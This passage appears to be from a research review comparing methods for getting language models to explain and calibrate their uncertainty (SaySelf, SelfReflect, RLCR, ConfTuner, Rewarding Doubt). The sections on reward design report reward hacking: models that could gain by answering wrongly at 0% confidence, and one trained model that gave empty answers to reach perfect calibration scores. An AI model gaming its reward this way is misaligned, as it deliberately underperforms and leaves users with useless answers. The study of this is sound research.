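| ParaRel | 7.4 | 7.2 |

SaySelf's lead is large on HotpotQA, its training set, and small on FEVER and ParaRel, where a gap of 0.2 on 100 questions could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the low mark on StrategyQA to its true-or-false questions, which usually produce only one or two clusters and so make the marks erratic. That may be part of the reason, but the model they trained only to state its self-consistency score got 8.1 on the same test set, so the format did not prevent a high mark.

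To check GPT-4's ratings, two PhD students rated 200 cases using the same instructions. The Spearman correlation between their average rating and GPT-4's was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both ranked the cases in the same order. This agreement is strong, but it could come mostly from easy cases, where the students and GPT-4 both gave plainly bad explanations low ratings.

The marking instructions are a bigger problem. Their one worked example is the same *Sky High* explanation that served as the template for the training data, and it is scored 9 out of 10 despite its loose wording about likelihoods. SaySelf's model learned to imitate that style, and GPT-4 and the students then used these instructions to mark its explanations, so the marks may partly measure resemblance to the template.

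### Good summaries and almost-good ones

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge can recognise a faithful summary. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer 3,000 questions 50 times each. The questions came from Natural Questions (real web searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short, hard factual questions). Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote three summaries of each set of answers. The good one gave all the main possibilities and their relative likelihoods, the bad one changed key facts, and the almost-good one contained only faithful statements but left out some possibilities or details.

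A metric passes if it gives the better summary the better score. The LLM judge used a prompt adapted from SaySelf's. The table includes some further pairs that the researchers built to test one difference at a time:

| Pair of summaries (better one first) | SelfReflect | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad | 99% | 98% |
| Good, almost good | 93% | 47% |
| Detailed, shortened | 93% | 60% |
| All options with likelihoods in words, most common answer only | 85% | 19% |
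| Likelihoods in words, plain list of options | 73% | 35% |
| Likelihoods in percentages, plain list of options | 80% | 35% |

The judge spotted changed facts nearly every time, but it did no better than chance at noticing omissions. It usually failed to prefer a summary with all the options over one that gave only the most common answer, and this distinction matters most when explaining a knowledge gap. Rates below 50% may partly reflect ties, since two decent summaries can easily get the same score out of 10. The results were similar on 334 other questions for which people wrote the summaries. There, SelfReflect preferred the good summary to the almost-good one 95% of the time, and the judge did so 54% of the time.

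Two details make this less damaging to SaySelf than it looks. The judge was Qwen 2.5 7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, and nobody ran GPT-4 on these pairs. The adapted prompt also includes a lenient example that gives 8 out of 10 to a summary omitting Lorentz and Zeeman, which may have led the judge to give high scores despite the omissions the test is meant to detect. Still, SelfReflect used the same 7B model for its predictions, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. GPT-4's marks for SaySelf's explanations probably show that they seldom contradict the samples, but are much weaker evidence that they are complete or get the likelihoods right.

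Other ways of comparing a summary with the samples also did poorly on the almost-good versions. Measuring the similarity of their embeddings picked the better summary 65% of the time. Changing SelfReflect to compare whole answers instead of single words cut how often it picked the better summary from 93% to 34%, and using only the probability of the true missing word, instead of the full prediction, cut it to 86%. Using a different model to fill the gaps made little difference, except that a very small one, with half a billion parameters, failed.

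#### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions provide an independent check on the metrics, because counting the samples gives the exact share of A, B, C and D answers. The researchers wrote some summaries with the correct percentages, some with only the most likely option, some that were overconfident and some with random percentages. They measured how far each summary's percentages were from the true shares, and tested how closely each metric's ranking of the summaries followed that distance.

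The LLM judge did better here question by question, with a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.65 for SelfReflect. Both reached 1.00 when the scores were first averaged over the whole dataset, but a perfect correlation is easier to reach that way because averaging leaves only a handful of summary types to rank. The judge's advantage also depended on the model that gave the answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, both scored 0.56 question by question, and on the averages SelfReflect scored 0.93 and the judge 0.72. The judge seems to do well when a summary states explicit percentages that it can compare with a tally, which is rarely possible with free-text answers.

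#### Human raters

Kirchhof and colleagues also showed raters ten answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 to each of 200 TriviaQA questions, along with two candidate summaries, and asked which summarised the answers better. Five people judged each pair. The candidates were Gemini's good and bad summaries, Phi-4's plain answer, and a summary that Phi-4 wrote after reasoning about the possibilities, without seeing the ten answers.

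Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. SelfReflect's alpha with the majority choice was 0.69, close to the 0.72 between individual raters, while the LLM judge's was 0.52. The judge did well only when one of the summaries was bad. When the choice was between the good summary and the plain answer, its alpha with people was −0.06, compared with 0.49 for SelfReflect.

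SelfReflect agreed least with people (0.33) on the choice between the plain answer and the reasoned summary, where the raters did not agree much with each other either (0.45). This matters because the paper's main finding about prompting depends on that comparison.

### Results across 20 models

The researchers compared four ways of getting a summary from a model, using 1,000 questions from each of the three datasets:

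- **Plain answer:** the model's greedy answer, with no attempt to describe alternatives.
- **Prompted summary:** the model receives an instruction to summarise all the possible answers and which are more likely.
- **Chain-of-thought summary:** the model first reasons about the possibilities and then summarises them.
- **Sample and summarise:** the model receives 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers and summarises those.

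These are the SelfReflect scores for six of the models, where lower is better. The second column gives the share of questions on which the model always gave the same answer, and the scores in the last column are based on 20 samples.

| Model | Always the same answer | Plain answer | Prompted summary | Chain-of-thought summary | Sample and summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
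| Ministral 8B | 25% | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking a model to describe its alternatives rarely beat the plain answer. Neither kind of prompt improved the score by more than 2 points, and only three fairly small models gained that much. For Gemma 3 27B, reasoning about the possibilities made the score 20 points worse. Sample and summarise with 20 answers beat the plain answer for every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, where they tied. On a separate set of questions, sample and summarise scored 88 for Qwen2.5 72B, about as well as people, whose summaries of that model's samples scored 90.

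The plain answer is a strong competitor. If a model answers Canberra every time, "It's Canberra" is a perfect summary, and adding "but it could be Sydney" can only make it worse. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half the questions. A method that always mentions alternatives loses points on that half and gains points on the other half only if it names the right ones. This helps explain why the prompts did more harm to larger models, which tend to answer more consistently. The prompts did, however, tell the model to give just one answer if only one was clear.

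The gain from sampling was largest where the model was least consistent. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5 72B always gave the same answer to only 18% of the questions, and sample and summarise improved its score from 95 to 87. On TriviaQA, it always gave the same answer to 85% of the questions, and its score improved only from 87 to 83. The gap narrowed further on HotpotQA when the prompt included background text from Wikipedia, because the models then had less to be unsure about.

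Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, did no better. QwQ 32B's score worsened from 96 for the plain answer to 105 for a summary written after reasoning, and the score of a DeepSeek model of the same size worsened from 96 to 108. These two results are weak evidence because the researchers could not switch off the reasoning in either model, so they took the sampled answers from Qwen2.5 32B, the model from which both descend. QwQ and the DeepSeek model were therefore penalized for failing to describe another model's answers. The two Qwen3 models make a fairer test because the researchers could sample them without reasoning. Reasoning worsened their scores by 3 points and 1 point, which is close to no effect.

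There is a difficulty even with Qwen3, because a model may answer differently when it reasons first. A summary written after reasoning could be faithful to the distribution of answers the model gives with reasoning, yet score badly against the answers it gives without reasoning. The paper compares the summary only with answers given without reasoning.

### Hedging on the wrong questions

To find out what goes wrong in chain-of-thought summaries, Kirchhof and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen2.5 72B. Gemini sorted 1,500 of its summaries by whether they offered one answer or several, and sorted the sampled answers in the same way:

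| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples disagree | 7% | 39% |

The samples disagreed on 46% of the questions, but the summaries hedged on 75%. On 36% of the questions, the summary offered alternatives although the samples agreed, and on another 7% it gave a single answer although they disagreed. So 43% of the summaries were wrong about whether there was any uncertainty to report. If the model had hedged on a random 75% of the questions, about 52% of its summaries would have been wrong in this way.

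The researchers conclude that whether a summary hedges depends very little on the samples. The breakdown by dataset mostly supports this. On SimpleQA, the model hedged on about 90% of questions whether or not its samples agreed. On TriviaQA there was some connection, and the model hedged on about 58% of questions where the samples agreed and 81% where they didn't.

The 36% is probably somewhat too high, because Gemini applied a looser standard to the samples. It counted them as agreeing even if one or two differed from the rest, whereas a summary counted as hedged if it mentioned a single less likely alternative. A model that gave one different answer among its samples and mentioned it in the summary would have been counted in the 36% even though it was faithful.

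Some of the paper's examples leave no such doubt. Asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, the model answered 1988 in all ten samples, but its summary suggested it might have been 1986. Asked when the Colombian town of Valdivia was founded, it gave ten different dates in ten samples. Its summary offered two dates in 1679, neither of which was among the ten. This case is among the 39% where both the summary and the samples express uncertainty, so the table understates how often the content of a hedge is wrong.

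Another question was which A-road passes through both Preston and Harrogate, in the north of England. Seven of the ten samples gave the A65, and three gave the correct answer, the A59. The chain-of-thought summary included the claim that no single road passes through both, and mentioned the A65 and the A683. An accurate summary of the samples would have given the reader the A59 as the second answer to check.

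Unfaithful summaries can still be useful. According to an LLM judge, Qwen2.5 72B's plain answers contained the correct answer 71% of the time and its chain-of-thought summaries 74%. The summaries were about two and a half times as long as the plain answers, and a longer list has more chances to include the correct answer. But sample and summarise included it 76% of the time, with shorter output than the chain-of-thought summaries.

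### What the score leaves out

Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that SelfReflect does not penalise length. Pasting all 50 samples together would probably get a near-perfect score and be useless to a reader, so they recommend reporting summary length along with the score. Sample and summarise shows the same problem. When asked for the highest award in the Boys' Brigade, a youth organisation, Qwen2.5 72B produced a summary with eleven possible awards. The summary is faithful, but a reader might have preferred "I don't know".

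The metric also gets about 5% of individual comparisons wrong, mostly when two summaries are nearly equal, so the researchers advise averaging over 1,000 questions. It needs a good number of reference samples too. When the researchers used only one, the plain answer scored better than sample and summarise, because the best summary of a single answer is that answer.

More fundamentally, the metric defines uncertainty as variation among samples, which favours sample and summarise because it is the only method that shows the model those samples. That advantage is legitimate if a model's uncertainty consists of sampling variation. But P(True), the probability that Kadavath and colleagues had models give to their own answers, need not match how often a model repeats an answer. An explanation based on P(True) might be informative and still score badly. The results therefore support a narrower claim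 than that a faithful explanation must be built from sampled answers. Showing models their own samples worked, while the prompts that the researchers tried did not get models to predict those samples, and fine-tuning did not fix this on new questions.

A faithful summary also repeats the model's errors. The researchers hope that this will matter less over time, as larger models reproduce their training data more accurately and their uncertainty comes closer to the real uncertainty about the facts. But Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, which gives some reason for doubt.

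A summary of answers also falls short of a full explanation of a knowledge gap. "Most likely the A65, but possibly the A59" lists the possible answers but doesn't identify the fact that would decide between them. SaySelf's explanation for the Howard Centre question went further by tracing two possible years back to uncertainty about which town the building is in. SelfReflect gives such an explanation credit only to the extent that it helps predict the words of the next answer.

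### The cost of sampling

Xu and colleagues objected to repeated sampling mainly because it is slow. In the Apple group's tests, a plain answer took 1.6 seconds of GPU time on average and a chain-of-thought summary 2.5 seconds. Sample and summarise took 3.7 seconds with 10 samples and 4.5 seconds with 20, so ten samples took only a little over twice as long as one plain answer. Reasoning models were slower, taking 2.0 seconds for a plain answer and 7.0 seconds with ten samples. These answers are only a sentence or so long, though, and the time would rise quickly if a model had to write several full reports to find out where they differ.

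For most models, twenty samples scored only about one point better than ten. The metric itself requires far more compute. A full evaluation on one dataset takes 67 minutes on a machine with eight high-end GPUs, although a rougher version with ten samples and 500 questions takes nine minutes.

SaySelf does its sampling during training, and its 9 million training samples are as many as sample and summarise would draw for 900,000 questions at ten samples each. SaySelf's samples also contain a chain of reasoning, so each one takes more compute. A popular chatbot would soon pass 900,000 questions, and training would then be the more efficient option if the explanations were equally faithful. For a small organisation that asks a few hundred questions a day, sample and summarise would stay more efficient for years.

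## The view that calibration comes from training the score

SaySelf and sample-and-summarise both depend on sampling many answers to each question, but researchers can also train a model's confidence using only whether its answers were right. The model answers a question and states its confidence, and a program checks the answer. Training then pushes the confidence up if the answer was right and down if it was wrong. Over thousands of questions, the model should learn to state 70% confidence in the kinds of answers it gets right 70% of the time. It never has to say which fact it is unsure about, so on this view calibration doesn't need an explanation.

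Li and colleagues, who developed ConfTuner, and the Munich researchers behind *Rewarding Doubt* come closest to holding this view. Both groups train only the score, and both prove that an honest score is optimal under their training objective. They leave out explanations but don't argue that explanations are useless. Other researchers only report results that favour the view. For instance, much of the AUROC of Xu and colleagues' SaySelf comes from a training stage that ignores what the explanation says. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also train a score, but their model writes about its uncertainty first, and they believe the writing helps.

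The main argument for training on outcomes is that every other label is an estimate. Like Xu and colleagues, Li and colleagues object to labels based on a group's average accuracy. They also object that agreement among samples is noisy and that another model's judgment introduces that model's biases. *Rewarding Doubt* adds that a model trained to copy such labels can only be as well calibrated as the labels are.

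Training on outcomes could also help with errors that every sample repeats. A model that always answers Sydney when asked for Australia's capital has a self-consistency score of 1, so training on that score teaches it to be certain, while training on outcomes penalises that certainty. If the model gets many similar questions wrong, it can learn to state a lower confidence on all of them. Its confidence would then be better calibrated but less faithful, because it would report doubt that does not appear in its samples.

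### Why an honest number scores best

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best score on average.

SaySelf's reward is proper because it is based on squared error. If the model states a confidence c and the true probability is p, the average squared error is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when c equals p.

*Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic rule, which gives log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The average reward changes with c at the rate p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is also zero when c equals p. The logarithmic rule punishes confident errors more severely than squared error does. A wrong answer stated at 99% confidence is penalized twice as much as one stated at 70% under squared error (0.98 against 0.49), but almost four times as much under the logarithmic rule (4.6 against 1.2). The logarithmic penalty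 for a wrong answer stated at 100% would be infinite, so the researchers cap the confidence just below that.

Xu and colleagues compute their ECE as the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an average difference of 0.42 if the model states 70% confidence, but only 0.30 if it states 100%. Their ECE therefore makes models that exaggerate their confidence look better calibrated, which is another reason to give more weight to SaySelf's AUROC.

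Damani and colleagues point out that a predictor with limited information can be uncertain about an answer even though the answer is already right or wrong. In practice, the true probability p is the share of right answers among those the model cannot tell apart. A proper rule therefore makes a model honest about the differences it can detect, but cannot make it detect more. A model that cannot tell easy questions from hard ones scores best by giving them all the same number. This does not help with what *CALIBER* (2026) calls failure prediction, the ability that AUROC measures.

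### Training the number alone

ConfTuner takes the probability that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100 and averages the squared error over them:

loss = Σ qᵢ × (outcome − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the model's probability of stating i%. If a model is equally likely to say 90% or 10% about a wrong answer, the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, and training makes the model more likely to say 10%. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model always states the available number closest to the true probability that its answer is correct.

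This method needs no reinforcement learning, because the formula covers every number the model could have stated. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which is about models that choose between fixed options, argues more generally that when the right answer is known, training directly on a scoring rule leads to the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the noise of sampling one response at a time.

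Even if the loss has a good optimum, training may not reach it. Averaged over five datasets, ConfTuner reduced ECE from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell only from 0.38 to 0.29, and ECE on HotpotQA, the training set, was still 0.42.

*Rewarding Doubt* does use reinforcement learning, but the model answers first and the researchers then treat the answer as fixed. Only the number that follows, from 0 to 10, affects the reward. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA:

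| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63% |
| Self-consistency | 0.11 | 0.82 | 62% |
| Trained probe | 0.02 | 0.82 | 59% |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.02 | 0.86 | 63% |

The trained score beat agreement among samples on both measures, although it adds only a few tokens to each answer. The probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was as well calibrated as the trained score and nearly as good at ranking. This suggests that the model already contained information about likely errors, and that training mainly taught it to report that information.

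*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different experiment. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. An analysis of the model's layers indicated that training had mostly improved a late step that turns an existing signal into a stated number.

The gains shrank on unfamiliar questions. With training on TriviaQA alone, *Rewarding Doubt* reduced ECE on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11, but AUROC was only 0.66. On a set of common-sense questions, ECE stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. *Rewarding Doubt* tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

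### When a wrong answer earns full marks

A model can also improve its calibration by changing its answers. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to Canberra being the capital of Australia. Under SaySelf's reward, "Canberra, 70%" earns 0.58 on average. "Atlantis, 0%" earns 1, because the answer is certainly wrong and the stated confidence is 0%.

Damani and colleagues close this loophole in their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), by adding a point for a right answer:

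R = I − (c − I)²

As in SaySelf's formula, I is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Atlantis, 0%" now earns 0 and "Canberra, 70%" earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. In general, an honest model earns p² on average, so a better answer always pays more. The table gives the average reward for an honest confidence under both formulas:

| Chance that the answer is right | SaySelf's reward | RLCR's reward |
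|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

SaySelf's reward is lowest for an answer with an even chance of being right, so whenever the model can't be certain, it would get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. Xu and colleagues' model did not do this in their tests, where SaySelf was on average more accurate than the other methods. The model had first been fine-tuned on right answers, and training with the reward took only about an hour, which may have left little time for it to learn to do so.

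Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further with only a squared-error reward, applied to the whole response. Its accuracy fell to zero on HotpotQA and the other datasets because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0, the best possible score.

They avoided the collapse by training only the analysis and the score, much as *Rewarding Doubt* trains only the score. Accuracy stayed at 62%, but ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08 and AUROC only 0.53. RLCR did better on both ECE and AUROC, perhaps because it trains the answer and the score together.

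### RLCR's design and results

Training starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The model learns to write its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. For HotpotQA, the prompt asks for specific uncertainties and for other approaches that might lead to a different answer. The reward depends on whether all four parts are present, and otherwise only on the answer and the confidence.

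Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of background text. They removed both paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and one of the two from another third. Many questions could therefore be answered only by guessing or from memory, so training encouraged low confidence scores on them.

The main comparison is with ordinary reasoning training, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward does not depend on confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Narrow Decision Models* also predicts that such a reward leads to overconfidence. The "other datasets" in the table are six that the model was not trained on. The classifier is a second model of the same size that predicts whether the first one is right.

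| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

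RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, it reduced ECE from 0.46 to 0.21. MIT EECS's article on the work, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, gives the reduction in calibration error as up to 90%. That matches the HotpotQA result, but the reduction on the other datasets was just over half.

Ordinary training is a very weak baseline, though. Its ECE is almost exactly the share of answers it gets wrong (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), which is what a model would score by always claiming 100% confidence. The classifier is a stronger baseline, and RLCR's lead over it in ECE is small. RLCR's clearest advantage is its AUROC on unfamiliar datasets, 0.68 compared with the classifier's 0.58. It also uses one model instead of two.

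Calibration varied widely around these averages. ECE was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got 12% of the answers right. If all of that error is overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 46%. When the researchers repeatedly sampled the same question from unfamiliar datasets, the model sometimes gave competing answers high confidence scores that added up to more than 100%.

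Training on maths problems with RLCR gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, and the classifier did equally well. The method also worked on other models, but less well on the newer Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with ordinary training.

### New rewards in 2026

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards give a model no incentive to answer wrongly. The reward must be proper, and when the stated confidence is close to 0, it must be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one. RLCR's reward just passes, since both answers get 0 at zero confidence. SaySelf's fails, because a wrong answer gets 1 at that confidence and a right one gets −1.

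The condition also limits how much weight the squared error can have. Doubling that weight in RLCR's formula changes an honest model's average reward from p² to 2p² − p, which is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. On those questions, the model would do better to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which gives a reward of 0.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with such rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some background text missing. Doubling the weight reduced accuracy by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, relative to training for correctness alone. The model had learned to give up mainly where it was likely to fail. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of hard maths problems but did no harm on an easier set. When the reward used squared error or the logarithmic rule and gave no point for a right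 answer, accuracy was at most 0.03% everywhere. Damani and colleagues saw no such behaviour on real questions when they trained for accuracy and calibration together, even with a logarithmic rule that allows it in theory.

These rewards depend only on whether the answer is right and on the confidence score, so they don't grade any text about uncertainty. Tan and colleagues also constructed rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, which could be useful where one kind of error is worse. But training with one reward that passes their test reduced accuracy on easy questions in the hard maths set from 53% to 33%, so a sound incentive does not ensure that training goes well.

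Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train a model's answers so that agreement among samples becomes a better sign of correctness. The model doesn't have to write about its uncertainty or state a number for its confidence. In training, it answers each question eight times. A correct answer gets the usual point, plus more if the other seven agree with it. A wrong answer gets more if the others disagree with it, so if all eight give the same wrong answer, none gets any reward. This directly discourages repeated errors, which sampling otherwise misses.

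Averaged over four datasets, Yu and colleagues' method had a lower ECE than RLCR for Llama-3.1-8B (0.11 against 0.16) and a higher AUROC (0.83 against 0.70). The comparison is not quite even, because they scored RLCR on a single answer but drew 16 samples for their own method and, for AUROC, counted a question as right if at least half of the samples were right. Their method also brings back the need to sample repeatedly for every question. And if training makes the model's wrong answers more varied, a summary of its samples might list many names that are not worth checking.

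They found that RLCR's stated confidence varied between responses that gave the same answer, and even for one fixed answer to a question. Damani and colleagues had found it mostly stable when they kept the answer fixed and resampled only the analysis. The two groups used different models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which may explain some of the difference.

In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the model states two numbers, its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning that led to it. The reward is RLCR's plus a penalty, and no part of the reward grades an explanation. The penalty grows with the gap between the two numbers after a right answer, and with the confidence in the reasoning after a wrong one.

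With the extra penalty, the reward is no longer proper. If both parts of the penalty had a weight of 1, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 70% chance of being right would be about 58%. Smaller weights would reduce this bias. A push towards lower numbers may still help models that start out overconfident. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on maths, ECE on maths questions was 0.18 with the penalty and 0.22 with RLCR. On other subjects it was 0.16 and 0.20. But AUROC on the other subjects was 0.54 for both methods, so their confidence scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

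Other work returns to training on labels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes a label halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of the particular answer. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, its right answers get a label of 85% and its wrong ones 35%. These labels still average 70%, and they also train the model to distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones, though they contain no explanation of the difference.

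### How much doubt, and about what

A score shows how much to doubt an answer, but not which fact to check. If a model answers the Howard Centre question with "1903, 45%", a reader checking it has to find out both which town the centre is in and when that town began. SaySelf's explanation identified the location as the uncertain step.

Training the score does not by itself make the analyses specific. RLCR's analyses of maths problems stayed generic and often did not mention particular steps of the solution, even though ECE had fallen to 0.10. To get more specific analyses, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They think the analysis contributes to calibration, and without it RLCR kept much but not all of its improvement in calibration.

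For some uses a confidence score is enough. A hospital system could send every answer scored below 60% to a doctor without knowing the reason for the doubt. Damani and colleagues used the scores to choose between several answers to the same question, and weighting each vote by its confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote.

Confidence scores can come closer to identifying the doubtful fact if a model attaches one to each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to do this in long answers. It reports that adding squared error to the reward works poorly there, because two long answers differ mostly in what they claim, which obscures differences in calibration. The method instead trains the model to prefer an answer with corrected confidence scores over the same answer with its original scores.

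A model could then give 45% to "the Howard Centre is in Letchworth" and 95% to "Letchworth began in 1903". The reader would know to check the location, but would not learn that the model's other candidate was Welwyn Garden City.

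## Can training make a single-pass explanation faithful?

Xu and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model can describe gaps in its own knowledge without drawing samples when it answers. Kirchhof and colleagues write in their ICLR abstract that modern models cannot reveal what they are uncertain about, even after "explicit finetuning". The two groups disagree partly about what the explanation has to get right.

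A model asked when the Howard Centre's town was founded can give its confidence ("1903, 45%"), the possible answers ("1903, or possibly 1920") or the missing fact ("I'm not sure which town the Howard Centre is in"). Only the last is a full knowledge-gap explanation. For a one-step question, such as the capital of Australia, the possible answers and the missing fact are nearly the same, because the doubtful fact is the answer itself. When a question takes several steps, a model could list the right possible answers without identifying the step that produced them.

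Researchers have had clear success in training models to state their degree of doubt, but little success in training them to state the options. Hardly anyone has properly measured how well models identify the missing fact.

### The fine-tuning experiment in SelfReflect

Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Qwen3 8B with its reasoning switched off. They used sample and summarise to produce 10,000 summaries of answers to questions from Natural Questions, and did the same for TriviaQA. They then trained the model to write each summary from the question alone. If this had worked, the model could have written in a single pass the kind of summary it otherwise writes only after reading its own samples.

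They tried two kinds of training, both of which adjust a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the summaries. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer the summary to its own greedy answer.

These are the SelfReflect scores for supervised fine-tuning, where lower is better and an epoch is one pass through the training data:

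| Training data | Epochs | Training questions | New questions, same dataset | New questions, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| Natural Questions | 20 | 87 | 93 | 98 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 98 | 95 | 94 |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | 20 | 92 | 98 | 94 |

With more epochs, the score kept improving on the training questions but not on new ones. The researchers conclude that the model memorised individual summaries and did not learn a general way to summarise its own distribution.

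The paper's main text reports no improvement on new questions, but the table, from the appendix, shows a small one. After five epochs of training on Natural Questions, the model improved by 2 points on new questions from that dataset. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the model trained on TriviaQA also reached 92 on Natural Questions. Both models got 1 point worse on new TriviaQA questions. Since the choice of training data made no difference, the models probably learned a general habit of mentioning alternatives. That habit would help on Natural Questions, where answers vary more, and hurt on TriviaQA. Qwen2.5 7B, a similar model, gave the same answer every time on 32% of the Natural Questions and 60% of the TriviaQA questions.

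The gain is also small compared with the gain from sampling. When given 20 samples to read, Qwen2.5 7B improved by 5 points on Natural Questions and Ministral 8B by 7.

DPO mostly made results worse, by 1 to 3 points at the lower learning rate and by up to 7 at the higher one. The choice of negative examples may explain this. When a model always gives the same answer to a question, its greedy answer is already the ideal summary, so training it to avoid greedy answers pushes it to hedge needlessly on such questions.

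The supervised results are more reliable than the DPO results, some of which are hard to interpret. In two of the DPO runs, the researchers set the parameter that scales the preference signal to zero. Under the standard formula this leaves nothing to learn, and the scores barely differ from those without DPO. The appendix also lists one combination of supervised fine-tuning and DPO twice, with a score of 97 on the training questions in one row and 90 in the other.

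### Whether this tests SaySelf

The experiment resembles SaySelf's supervised stage, since both turn sampled answers into a text and train the model to write that text without the samples. But Kirchhof and colleagues did not train or score SaySelf itself, and the two set-ups differ in ways that could matter:

| | SelfReflect's fine-tuning | SaySelf |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10,000 | Up to 90,000, less the questions dropped |
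| Questions | Mostly one fact | Usually several facts |
| Text to learn | The model's summary of its answers | GPT-4's explanation of why the answers differ |
| What the model writes | A summary in place of an answer | An answer, an explanation and a score |
| Judge of faithfulness | SelfReflect score | GPT-4's marks out of 10 |

The amount of data is probably the most important difference. A model can memorise 10,000 short summaries in 20 passes, but memorising several times as many is harder. Kirchhof's group varied the number of passes but not the number of examples, so we can't tell from their results whether more examples would have helped. They also fine-tuned only one model with 8 billion parameters, which is a narrow basis for the abstract's claim that models fail "across the board".

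The effect of training also depends on the type of question. A model trained on HotpotQA can learn reusable patterns, such as expressing doubt about which town an obscure building is in. TriviaQA and Natural Questions have fewer intermediate steps, so a faithful summary there consists mostly of particular names or dates. The model has to predict which wrong names or dates it would produce, and patterns learned from other questions help little with that.

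SelfReflect's test is stricter than the LLM judge that gave SaySelf's explanations high scores. Those explanations might do no better than Qwen3's summaries on SelfReflect's test. The two results are compatible, because a model could learn to write plausible explanations that still leave out most of what its samples contain.

Kirchhof and colleagues mention one other method of this kind, by Yang and colleagues (2024), which trains a model to write which facts it is uncertain about. Kirchhof and colleagues object that this work, too, relied on a simple LLM judge.

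### Measuring the degree of doubt

Most research on faithful training has the more modest aim of getting the model to give one answer, worded as confidently as its samples justify, without naming alternatives.

The usual measure is conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), from Yona and colleagues. It scores each response's faithfulness as 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence. It then sorts the responses into ten bins by how much the samples agree, averages faithfulness within each bin, and averages the bins with equal weight.

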